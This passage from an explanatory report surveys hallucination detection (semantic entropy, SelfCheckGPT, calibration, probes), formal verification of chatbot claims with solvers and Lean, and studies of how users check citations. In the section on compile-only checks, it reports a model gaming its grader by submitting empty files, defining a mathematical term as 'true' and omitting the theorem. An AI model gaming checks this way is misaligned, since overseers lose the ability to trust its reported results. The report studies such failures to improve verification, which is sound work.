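Now suppose all ten answers give 1881 because the model's training data confused the museum with the customs house it occupies. The answers form one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is zero. This is the best possible score, even though the answer is false. Semantic entropy detects answers that vary between samples, so it misses an error repeated in every sample.

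Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Retrieval can also make a false answer consistent. If the April Fool's article about microscopic bees is in the input every time, the model may repeat the story in all ten answers.

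Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. When a model answered that BSkyB's digital service launched in 1998, some samples gave only the year and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two versions in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Samples can also match by chance. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce ten matching samples in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name sampling noise and unstable grouping as the main weaknesses of such methods. They reword the question between samples, which improved detection on two sets of questions.

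### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy over wordings averaged 0.691.

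Longer text is harder to check by repeated sampling, because one biography may describe someone's family and another their career. The researchers therefore extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy was again better at identifying false claims than asking the model whether each claim was true.

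SelfCheckGPT, published a year earlier, handles long text more directly. It generates further versions of the whole passage and checks each original sentence against them:

score = samples that do not support the sentence ÷ all samples

If 14 of 20 new descriptions of the museum support "It opened in 1974", the sentence scores 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3, the fraction that don't support it. In this version of the method, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. Versions that need less computation use a small entailment model or count how often the sentence's words occur in the samples.

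Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, far more than one would expect from a current model. The researchers scored each method by its average precision, which is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73%. Average token probability scored 83%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93%.

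Replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article made almost no difference on the same task. It helped much more with finding the completely wrong sentences in passages that were only partly wrong, where the score rose from 53% to 65%. Evidence is therefore most valuable when an answer mixes truth and error, as chatbot answers often do. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares single facts instead of sentences, which should help with such mixtures.

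### Later tests on long answers and reasoning models

In a later study, semantic entropy no longer outperformed simpler measures. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, adapted it to long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, where it scored 0.71, the same as a simple measure of token probability. On short trivia questions it scored 0.81, while entropy over tokens scored 0.84. One likely reason is that the researchers scored only the tokens of the answer itself, such as a name, which removes most of the variation in phrasing.

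Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compared several signals on seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Signal | Answers needed per question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length of the reasoning | 1 | 0.70 |
| Length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.78 |
| Doubt in the reasoning and stated confidence (SelfDoubt) | 1 | 0.79 |

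Asking the model once for its confidence as a percentage worked about as well as sampling ten answers. But the test was poorly suited to semantic entropy because all the questions were multiple-choice, and single-letter answers leave few different wordings to group.

SelfDoubt counts phrases in the chain of thought that express doubt, such as "maybe", and phrases that announce a check, such as "let me verify":

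ratio = doubt phrases ÷ (checking phrases + 1)

When the reasoning contained no doubt phrases, 96% of answers were correct, compared with about 80% overall. This was the case for a quarter of the questions, but the share ranged from 53% for Claude to under 1% for Gemini. The researchers could read only summaries of these two models' reasoning, so a provider could change the signal by changing how it summarises, without changing the model. After reviewing the 54 answers marked wrong, the researchers put the rate of real errors at 0.6%. This review could only lower the error rate, because it did not cover answers marked correct, some of which may also be mislabelled.

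Reasoning can make a model's final answer a misleading guide to its uncertainty. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. When they reasoned before answering, the entropy of the final answer predicted errors worse than chance, while the entropy of the reasoning scored 0.79. A model may consider several possibilities in its reasoning and then state the wrong one with high probability. These results may not hold for text-only models.

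### Stated confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. The following figures are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
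| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 12.5 percentage points, or 0.125

This model is overconfident at every level. To be useful, its confidence figures need to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model gets 74.5% of its answers right, so if it stated 74.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but readers couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

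Recent evidence on reasoning models appears to conflict. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.48 for non-reasoning models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes reasoning models as overconfident on factual questions. It reports a calibration error of 0.542 for Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, on one group of question sets.

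Both results can be right, because confidence that is always 20 points too high correlates perfectly with accuracy but is poorly calibrated. The studies also used different models and questions, and even the five better models were overconfident on some tasks, such as logical reasoning.

The usual training of reasoning models may be part of the problem. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models rewarded for verifiably correct answers are systematically overconfident. Such a reward gives a hesitant mistake the same score as a confident one. The paper also found that, on programming tasks, the models' stated confidence clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers.

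Several groups have tried to correct this with further training. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model learned to state low confidence in many of its wrong answers without losing accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts by training models to use a wider range of confidence figures, and reports better calibration across 16 tests. Neither method corrects the answers.

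### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes for each token as it writes. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and p is 0.73. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this still takes far less computation than producing the token.

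To create labeled training examples, Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each name, date and citation as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. A false item may be wrong in only some of its tokens, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so the training rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in the item.

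These labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged items as false.

The probes nevertheless did much better than the other signals. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added training |
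|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The method in the last column also trains small matrices inside the model (a technique called LoRA), which can change what the model writes unless the training penalises such changes. Because a probe scores each token immediately, a system can flag an invented name as it appears or stop the answer there.

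Even the best probe isn't accurate enough for routine use. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of true items in long answers, it catches about 70% of false ones. If one name or date in ten is false, fewer than half of those it flags will actually be false. When the researchers made Llama decline to answer whenever a token scored too high, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

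The probes are also designed to detect invented items, not false relations between real ones. For example, "George Harrison wrote 'Yesterday'" is false, although the musician and the song are both real. The researchers also didn't train the probes to find statements that contradict a supplied document, which is what a user would need if Claude had Illingworth's article in its input when it produced the 27% figure.

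A follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network that can learn more complicated patterns, and reports better detection. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a probe only during training. The probe scores a model's own answers, and a model from the same family then learns to state those scores as its confidence. This cut Qwen3-14B's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on question sets like those in the training data, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other question sets. Users of such a model would get some of the benefit of a probe without access to the model's activations.

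### What a probe detects

Researchers disagree about what these classifiers detect. They could respond to the truth of a statement, the model's confidence in it, or features that happened to accompany false statements in the training examples. Any of these would produce good scores on data similar to the training examples, but only a classifier that responds to truth would catch a falsehood the model had learned thoroughly.

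Some of Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that the probes detect more than surface features. The probes were trained on names, dates and short trivia answers, but they also detected wrong solutions in mathematics. When probes from five models assessed another model's text, they usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their usual result. The researchers conclude that the probes mostly capture general features of factuality.

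Another of their results fits the confidence explanation better. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because that text contains facts the smaller model reading it hasn't learned. If so, the probe depends on what its own model has learned, and it would miss a misconception that both models share. Earlier interpretability research that they cite also found internal features that track whether a model recognises a name and influence whether it answers or declines.

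Farquhar and colleagues give the main evidence that probes depend on their training set. They trained a simple classifier on a model's final activations to predict wrong answers. It averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. More varied training may reduce the problem, since their classifier had only 400 training questions per set, while Obeso and colleagues used thousands of long answers. Still, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

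The labels are also a problem. Obeso and colleagues counted an item as hallucinated if Claude couldn't find enough information about it, so a probe may learn to flag obscure facts because they are hard to confirm online. Good transfer between models doesn't rule this out, since the same facts are hard to confirm whichever model states them.

Testing probes on common misconceptions that a model repeats every time, and on obscure truths about which its answers vary, could show whether the probes detect truth or confidence. A probe that detects truth would flag only the misconceptions, and one that detects confidence would do the reverse. On present evidence, it is safer to treat a probe's score as a sign of how well the model has learned a subject than as a judgment of whether the claim is true.

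### Who can run each method

| Method | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One answer | Any user |
| SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy | Repeated answers and a program to compare them | Any user in principle, auditors in practice |
| Doubt phrases in the reasoning | The chain of thought or a summary | Users of products that display it |
| Token probability, standard semantic entropy | Probabilities for each token | Customers of providers that return them |
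| Probes | Internal activations, and so the model's parameters | The developer, or anyone if the model is open |

An outside auditor could also run a commercial model's answer through an open model and apply a probe to the open model. Obeso and colleagues' results on transfer suggest that this can work, but their study tested only open models. The probes also did worse on text from larger models, so they may work less well on answers from the most capable ones.

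*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, including summaries, code and tool use. Access to internal signals raised the best achievable scores but didn't reliably improve detection. The usefulness of stated confidence varied widely between tasks and models. A single model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the answers, so its mistakes affect all the comparisons.

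### Showing the signals to auditors

Most of these methods require programming. LLM-FACETS, a free tool that Lucas and colleagues released in May 2026, displays token probabilities in a web browser for people such as compliance officers. It colours each token of an answer:

| Colour | Token probability |
|---|---|
| Dark green | 0.8 or more |
| Light green | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Orange | 0.2 to 0.4 |
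| Red | Below 0.2 |

Pointing at a token shows its exact value and the alternatives the model considered. The display works only with providers that return probabilities, of which Lucas and colleagues name OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. It doesn't yet support open models that an auditor runs locally.

The colours have the same weakness as any method based on token probability. In an answer about the Harbour Museum, the opening word "It" could be orange merely because the model might have begun with "The", while "1881", a false date that the model had learned thoroughly, would be dark green. Lucas and colleagues also warn that the same probability can mean different things in different models, so an auditor shouldn't use the colours to compare the reliability of two chatbots. They have not yet tested the tool with the professionals it is meant for.

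LLM-FACETS can also show the share of an answer's claims that a supplied document supports, which helps catch errors that the colours miss. But these scores are easy to misread. In one worked example, Lucas and colleagues explain a score of 0.6 as three unsupported claims out of five. By their own definition, it means that three claims are supported and two are not.

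## Translating claims into formal logic

Formal logic can give a definite verdict on a single claim, whereas probabilities and checkers' scores leave some doubt. A person or a language model translates the claim and its premises into a logical language, and a program then checks whether the claim follows from the premises. Researchers call this translation formalisation, or autoformalisation when a model does it.

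The proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, not that the premises are true or that the logical version means the same as the original words.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a company lets employees take parental leave once they have completed at least twelve months of service, and not before. A correct translation is:

entitled ⇔ months ≥ 12

Here "months" is the number of completed months, and ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false. Now suppose a language model translates the rule as "more than twelve months". For an employee who has completed exactly twelve, the proof runs:

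1. entitled ⇔ months > 12 (the translated rule)
2. months = 12 (her record)
3. 12 > 12 is false (arithmetic)
4. She is not entitled.

A proof checker accepts all of this, because the mistake is in the first line, which it takes as given. The employee has to wait another full month, until her record shows thirteen months. Everyone else gets the right decision, so the company could use the rule for years without noticing the mistake.

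The translation also needs to cover the words "and not before." Without them, it establishes only that twelve months are enough for leave, so the program can't prove that an employee with eight months has to wait.

This problem is older than language models. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that the code met a formal specification. They had to revise the specification extensively to make it match what they wanted the system to do.

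### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a service of this kind since August 2025. The announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's answers follow a company's rules. The service works in five steps:

1. **Translate the policy.** A language model turns a document, such as a staff handbook, into variables and rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial uses, each rule has a formal expression and a version in ordinary language.
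2. **Test it.** AWS recommends generated scenarios for checking the rules, and sample questions and answers for checking the translation.
3. **Deploy it.** The customer saves a fixed version and attaches it to the chatbot's safety filter.
4. **Translate the answer.** A user writes, "I've worked here for exactly a year. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes. A language model turns this into the premise months = 12 and the claim that the user is entitled.
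5. **Solve.** A solver, which is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true together, compares the claim with the rules. The customer's own software receives the verdict.

To test a claim, a solver typically adds its opposite to the rules and premises. If no values can make all of them true, the claim must follow. The solver then adds the claim itself, and if that is impossible, the claim must be false. With the correct leave rule, the main verdicts would be:

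| Verdict | Meaning | The chatbot says "You can take leave" and the user has said |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim must be true | "I've completed twelve months" |
| Invalid | The claim must be false | "I've completed eight months" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Nothing about length of service |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other | "Eight months" in one message and "fourteen" in the next |

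The last verdict is necessary because anything follows from contradictory premises. Without it, the solver could declare both "you can take leave" and "you can't" valid.

AWS's promise of rigour applies to the solver, but language models do the translation in steps 1 and 4. With the mistranslated leave rule, the service would label the chatbot's correct "yes" invalid and an incorrect "no" valid.

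The customer can reduce such errors by defining the variables carefully. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. One of its examples describes "tenureMonths" as the number of months the employee has worked. Even this description doesn't specify whether a month of unpaid absence counts. If a description is too vague, the service may report that the translation is ambiguous or choose the wrong variable.

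AWS advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%, which is the company's own figure and a maximum. A single percentage also doesn't show both how often wrong answers pass and how often correct answers go unconfirmed. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the service labels 500 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones valid. Then 99% of the "valid" verdicts are right, but 5% of the wrong answers have passed and 400 correct answers have no confirmation. A customer needs both error rates, measured on its own policy.

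### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics is the subject best suited to formalisation, because mathematicians already define most of their terms precisely and proving a theorem requires no evidence about the world.

Many of them use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The total length of the film trilogy from earlier sections makes a very short theorem:

`theorem total : 178 + 179 + 201 = 558 := rfl`

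The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, which has Lean calculate both sides and compare them. Proofs of harder theorems often use tactics, small programs that look for the necessary steps. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any that doesn't follow, so a language model can try any approach. A reader only has to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and doesn't contain `sorry`, the keyword for an unfilled gap.

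The theorem about 558 doesn't mention films, however. Only a person who knows where the numbers came from can say that it gives the length of the trilogy. Lean's notation can also differ from ordinary usage. It accepts this theorem as well:

`theorem half : 7 / 2 = 3 := rfl`

By default, Lean treats the 7 and 2 in 7 / 2 as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so the result is 3. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists several such conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. If a model used natural numbers to formalise a claim about money, it could prove the false claim that two people who split €7 equally get €3 each.

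*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a small change can empty a theorem of its content. The original says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For example, an unbroken curve drawn from 0 to 1, including both ends, has a highest point. The paper gives three Lean versions:

- **Faithful.** If the set isn't empty, it contains a point x whose value is at least as high as that of every point y.
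- **Missing condition.** The same, but without requiring that the set isn't empty. This is false, because an empty set has no points.
- **Wrong order.** For every point y, there is a point x whose value is at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Someone would probably notice the missing condition, because the statement is false without it and cannot be proved. The version with the wrong order is more dangerous because it has a one-line proof, and a reader who sees only that Lean accepted it may think the original theorem has been proved.

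### How often formalisations are wrong

Lean code compiles if Lean accepts it without errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested whether several systems could translate mathematical statements into Lean without changing their meaning. The paper's own agent, a language model with access to tools, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but its translations met the paper's criterion for faithfulness for only 57.7% of the statements. About a third of the translations that compiled were therefore judged unfaithful.

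This gap of 29.5 percentage points was the largest in the study. The smallest was 1.3 points, but a small gap is not necessarily a good result, since a system whose code rarely compiles can't have a large one. Some of the judgements are also uncertain. The researchers reviewed 268 of the rejections and found that 18 statements in the test set were themselves defective.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes what can happen when a program counts any file that compiles as a success. In the first run, all five formalisations were empty files, which compile. When the researchers required non-empty files, the model defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "true". After they ruled that out, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. The paper does not establish how many compiling formalisations are unfaithful overall, and no purely syntactic check can determine that.

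### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) introduced the largest test of this approach so far. The company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families of related work.

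About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that results without a formalisation may contain errors. It has promised to correct them quickly and to keep the earlier versions public. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. The two figures don't add up to 100%, perhaps because they count different things.

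Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others relied on the same construction. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, making changes that ranged from repairing proofs to correcting a citation. Reports differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's internal audit found the sign error.

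The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs. This is expected, because Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks that most of the results are correct or repairable, but that some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University also told Retraction Watch that he expects more.

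Even for the formalised results, a mathematician has to compare the Lean theorem with the manuscript, and unclear writing can make this difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

### When the two proofs differ

A Lean theorem can match the author's claim exactly while its proof differs from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof based on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate their proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors,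 (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. A student who submitted the faulty proof for checking could easily conclude that it was right.

The usual procedure encourages this. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and no step compares that proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a prominent result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published Lean code with it. One lemma, a smaller result used in the main proof, limits how sharply a certain function can vary. In the paper, the limit for m derivatives of the function depends on m + 4 derivatives of the input:

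‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The closest Lean theorem has m + 5 on the right. It is weaker because it requires information about one more derivative. For another estimate, which concerns pressure, the Lean code proves a different limit by a different method.

These differences probably don't affect the main theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean code, provided it states the theorem correctly. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma about m + 4 derivatives can't rely on the code, because the lemma isn't in it. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, not that it is wrong.

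### Ways to test a formalisation

Before using the leave rule, the company in the earlier example could ask a second model to translate the formula back into ordinary language. The model should not see the original rule, or it may repeat that rule instead of translating the formula. If the translation says "more than twelve months", a careful reader can spot the difference from the original.

A readable version can help people considerably. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that describes which requests a cloud system's access rules allow. In their user study, it raised people's accuracy in reviewing rule changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task. To catch bad descriptions, the tool counts the requests that the description covers, compares them with those the rules allow, and falls back on a formally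 derived version if the match is too poor. Ordinary back-translation has no such safeguard, and as Bastounis and colleagues point out, the second translation can also be wrong, so someone has to check it too.

The company could also have several models translate the rule independently and use a solver to look for a case where the translations differ. For "months ≥ 12" and "months > 12", the only such case is months = 12. The company can then ask its personnel department whether an employee with exactly twelve months should get leave, a question that requires no knowledge of logic. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses this method and treats lasting disagreement as a sign that the original wording is ambiguous. "After twelve months" can reasonably be translated as either formula. But if every model makes the same mistake, the solver finds no difference,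 just as semantic entropy misses an error that a model repeats in every sample.

Trying concrete cases is the simplest test, and it works even if all the translations share a mistake. It does require the right cases:

| Completed months | "At least twelve" | "More than twelve" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | No leave | No leave |
| 12 | Leave | No leave |
| 13 | Leave | Leave |

A tester who tried only 6 and 24 months would miss the error. The expected results also have to come from the original rule. If the model that mistranslated the rule also writes the test cases, they may list "no leave" as the correct result at 12 months, and the faulty translation would pass. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies formalisation to software, uses agents to generate tests but lets a user review them for this kind of mistake.

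Another test changes a number in the text and translates it again, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) does for proofs. If the rule is changed from 12 months to nine but the formula still has 12, the model has not followed the text. This test would not reveal the error in the leave rule, because a translation with "more than nine" would have the correct number but the same mistake.

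For a short rule with numbers, comparing translations is probably the best first step, because the solver finds the critical case by itself. A person should still try the values at each limit, in case the translations share an error. Checking translations is harder in research mathematics, because two correct translations of a theorem can look very different and can be hard to prove equivalent.

### Which everyday claims can be formalised

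A solver can settle a claim only if someone has stated the relevant rules and facts precisely. The examples used so far differ a lot in this respect:

| Claim | Can a solver settle it? |
|---|---|
| "You can take parental leave" | Yes, given the rule and the employee's length of service |
| "The trilogy lasts 558 minutes" | Only the addition; the running times need a source |
| "Dogs are allowed in the museum" | Not from "assistance dogs are welcome", which leaves other dogs open |
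| "The museum opened in 1974" | Only if a reliable record of the date is among the premises |
| "It is the most charming museum in town" | No, because people don't agree on what makes a museum charming |

The service is therefore most useful for things like eligibility, prices, deadlines and refunds, where an organisation wrote the rules itself and can correct the translation. The dog example shows another advantage. A language model may accept the sentence about assistance dogs as support, but a solver returns "satisfiable", as long as the translation distinguishes assistance dogs from dogs in general.

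Most factual claims in chatbot answers are more like the opening date. They are easy to write as formulas but hard to check, so they need the search for evidence described earlier.

A solver can't apply a vague term, such as "reasonable notice" in a contract. The company could define it as 30 days, but a proof would then rely on that definition, and a court might decide that 30 days was unreasonable. AWS likewise warns that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations, predict future events or replace human judgement in subjective decisions.

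Bastounis and colleagues argue that ambiguity also limits what any program can do in mathematics. They report a proof that resolving ambiguity is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can solve it. Their result covers all possible mathematical texts, including those in which a phrase's meaning depends on the answer to another hard problem. It doesn't rule out reliable translation of a leave policy with a handful of variables.

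The claim that Illingworth's article "proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%" falls between these cases. To formalise it fully, someone would have to define what counts as memory, how to measure it and what the 27% is relative to. Even then, a solver could not derive the figure from the article, which contains no data on memory. The wrong date in the same summary is much easier to check. Given the premise that the article was published in 2018 and in no other year, a solver can prove that "published in 2019" is false.

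## What users do with sources, reasoning and warnings

Shen and colleagues argued that summaries of training data can be accurate and still change nothing. Links, displayed reasoning, confidence scores and proofs likewise prevent mistakes only if readers use them. Researchers have measured how far people trust an answer, whether they check it, and whether their final decision is right. These outcomes can change independently. For example, a link may raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens it, and someone who opens it may still decide wrongly.

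### Researchers thinking aloud

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, explore literature and develop research questions with AI. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants thought aloud as they used a chatbot of their choice and two specialised tools: Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them.

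Nine of the 15 worried about where the tools' information came from. "I don't even know how many databases it has access to," said a doctoral student in library science, who felt he couldn't report his sources with certainty in a study.

Seven participants regarded invented content as a failure of transparency. They complained that fluent text hides the lack of a source, so a made-up sentence looks the same as one based on a paper. Real references could also be irrelevant. A neuroscience student said of one, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

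Eight of the 15 participants checked details by hand, often verifying the same names, years and citations more than once. All 15 also used shortcuts, such as trusting a paper because they knew its author. Newcomers to a field can't use that shortcut, and an associate professor in the group doubted that students would recognise which information applied to their work. Ten participants used AI only for low-stakes tasks.

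These researchers took missing source information seriously and lost time because of it. But people may check more when someone is watching. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time in a think-aloud study, but 25.8% of the time in an online experiment with different participants. The tasks also differed, so observation may explain only part of the gap.

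### How often people check

Most people say they check at least some answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Respondents most often checked answers by looking for more information online or reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. About 81% had noticed false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days.

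Records of what people do show far less checking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, of the Pew Research Center, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025:

| Action after a Google search page | With an AI Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% of visits | |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
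| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows Overviews more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, so the two columns cover different mixes of searches. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for search wording and each person's habits. They retrieved the search pages in April, weeks after the visits, and counted only the first three cited sources. They may have missed some clicks, but probably too few to bring the 1% close to what people report in surveys.

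The survey and the browsing records are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say she sometimes checks. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking.

Chatbot users check somewhat more, at least in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. Participants checked the citations of 193 out of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports the highest rates for ChatGPT among the systems it compared, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly high even for systems with less accurate references.

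### Links and trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, randomly assigned 4,927 American adults to different versions of Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each text was. Adding links raised their trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. When each question was analyzed separately, the increase was statistically significant for three of the nine, including those on inflation and on jobs replaced by AI.

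Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. They took the random links from other participants' questions, so anyone who looked at the address could probably see it was off topic. An invented reference on the right subject is harder to spot, which may be why Li and Aral found no difference. When people checked the random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

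*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public site of the same name, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each citation supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.285), and the tendency was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273).

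These are correlations, and the answers may have differed in other ways that users liked. A vote also expresses a preference, which may not be the same as trust. Still, training a model on such votes could reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as good ones.

### Explanations, links and final decisions

Trust is harmless if the answer is right, so the most important outcome is the decision. Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, with two possible answers, and showed them a prepared response from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Its response came with an explanation, with three links, with both or with neither. The table shows how often the participants' own final answers were right:

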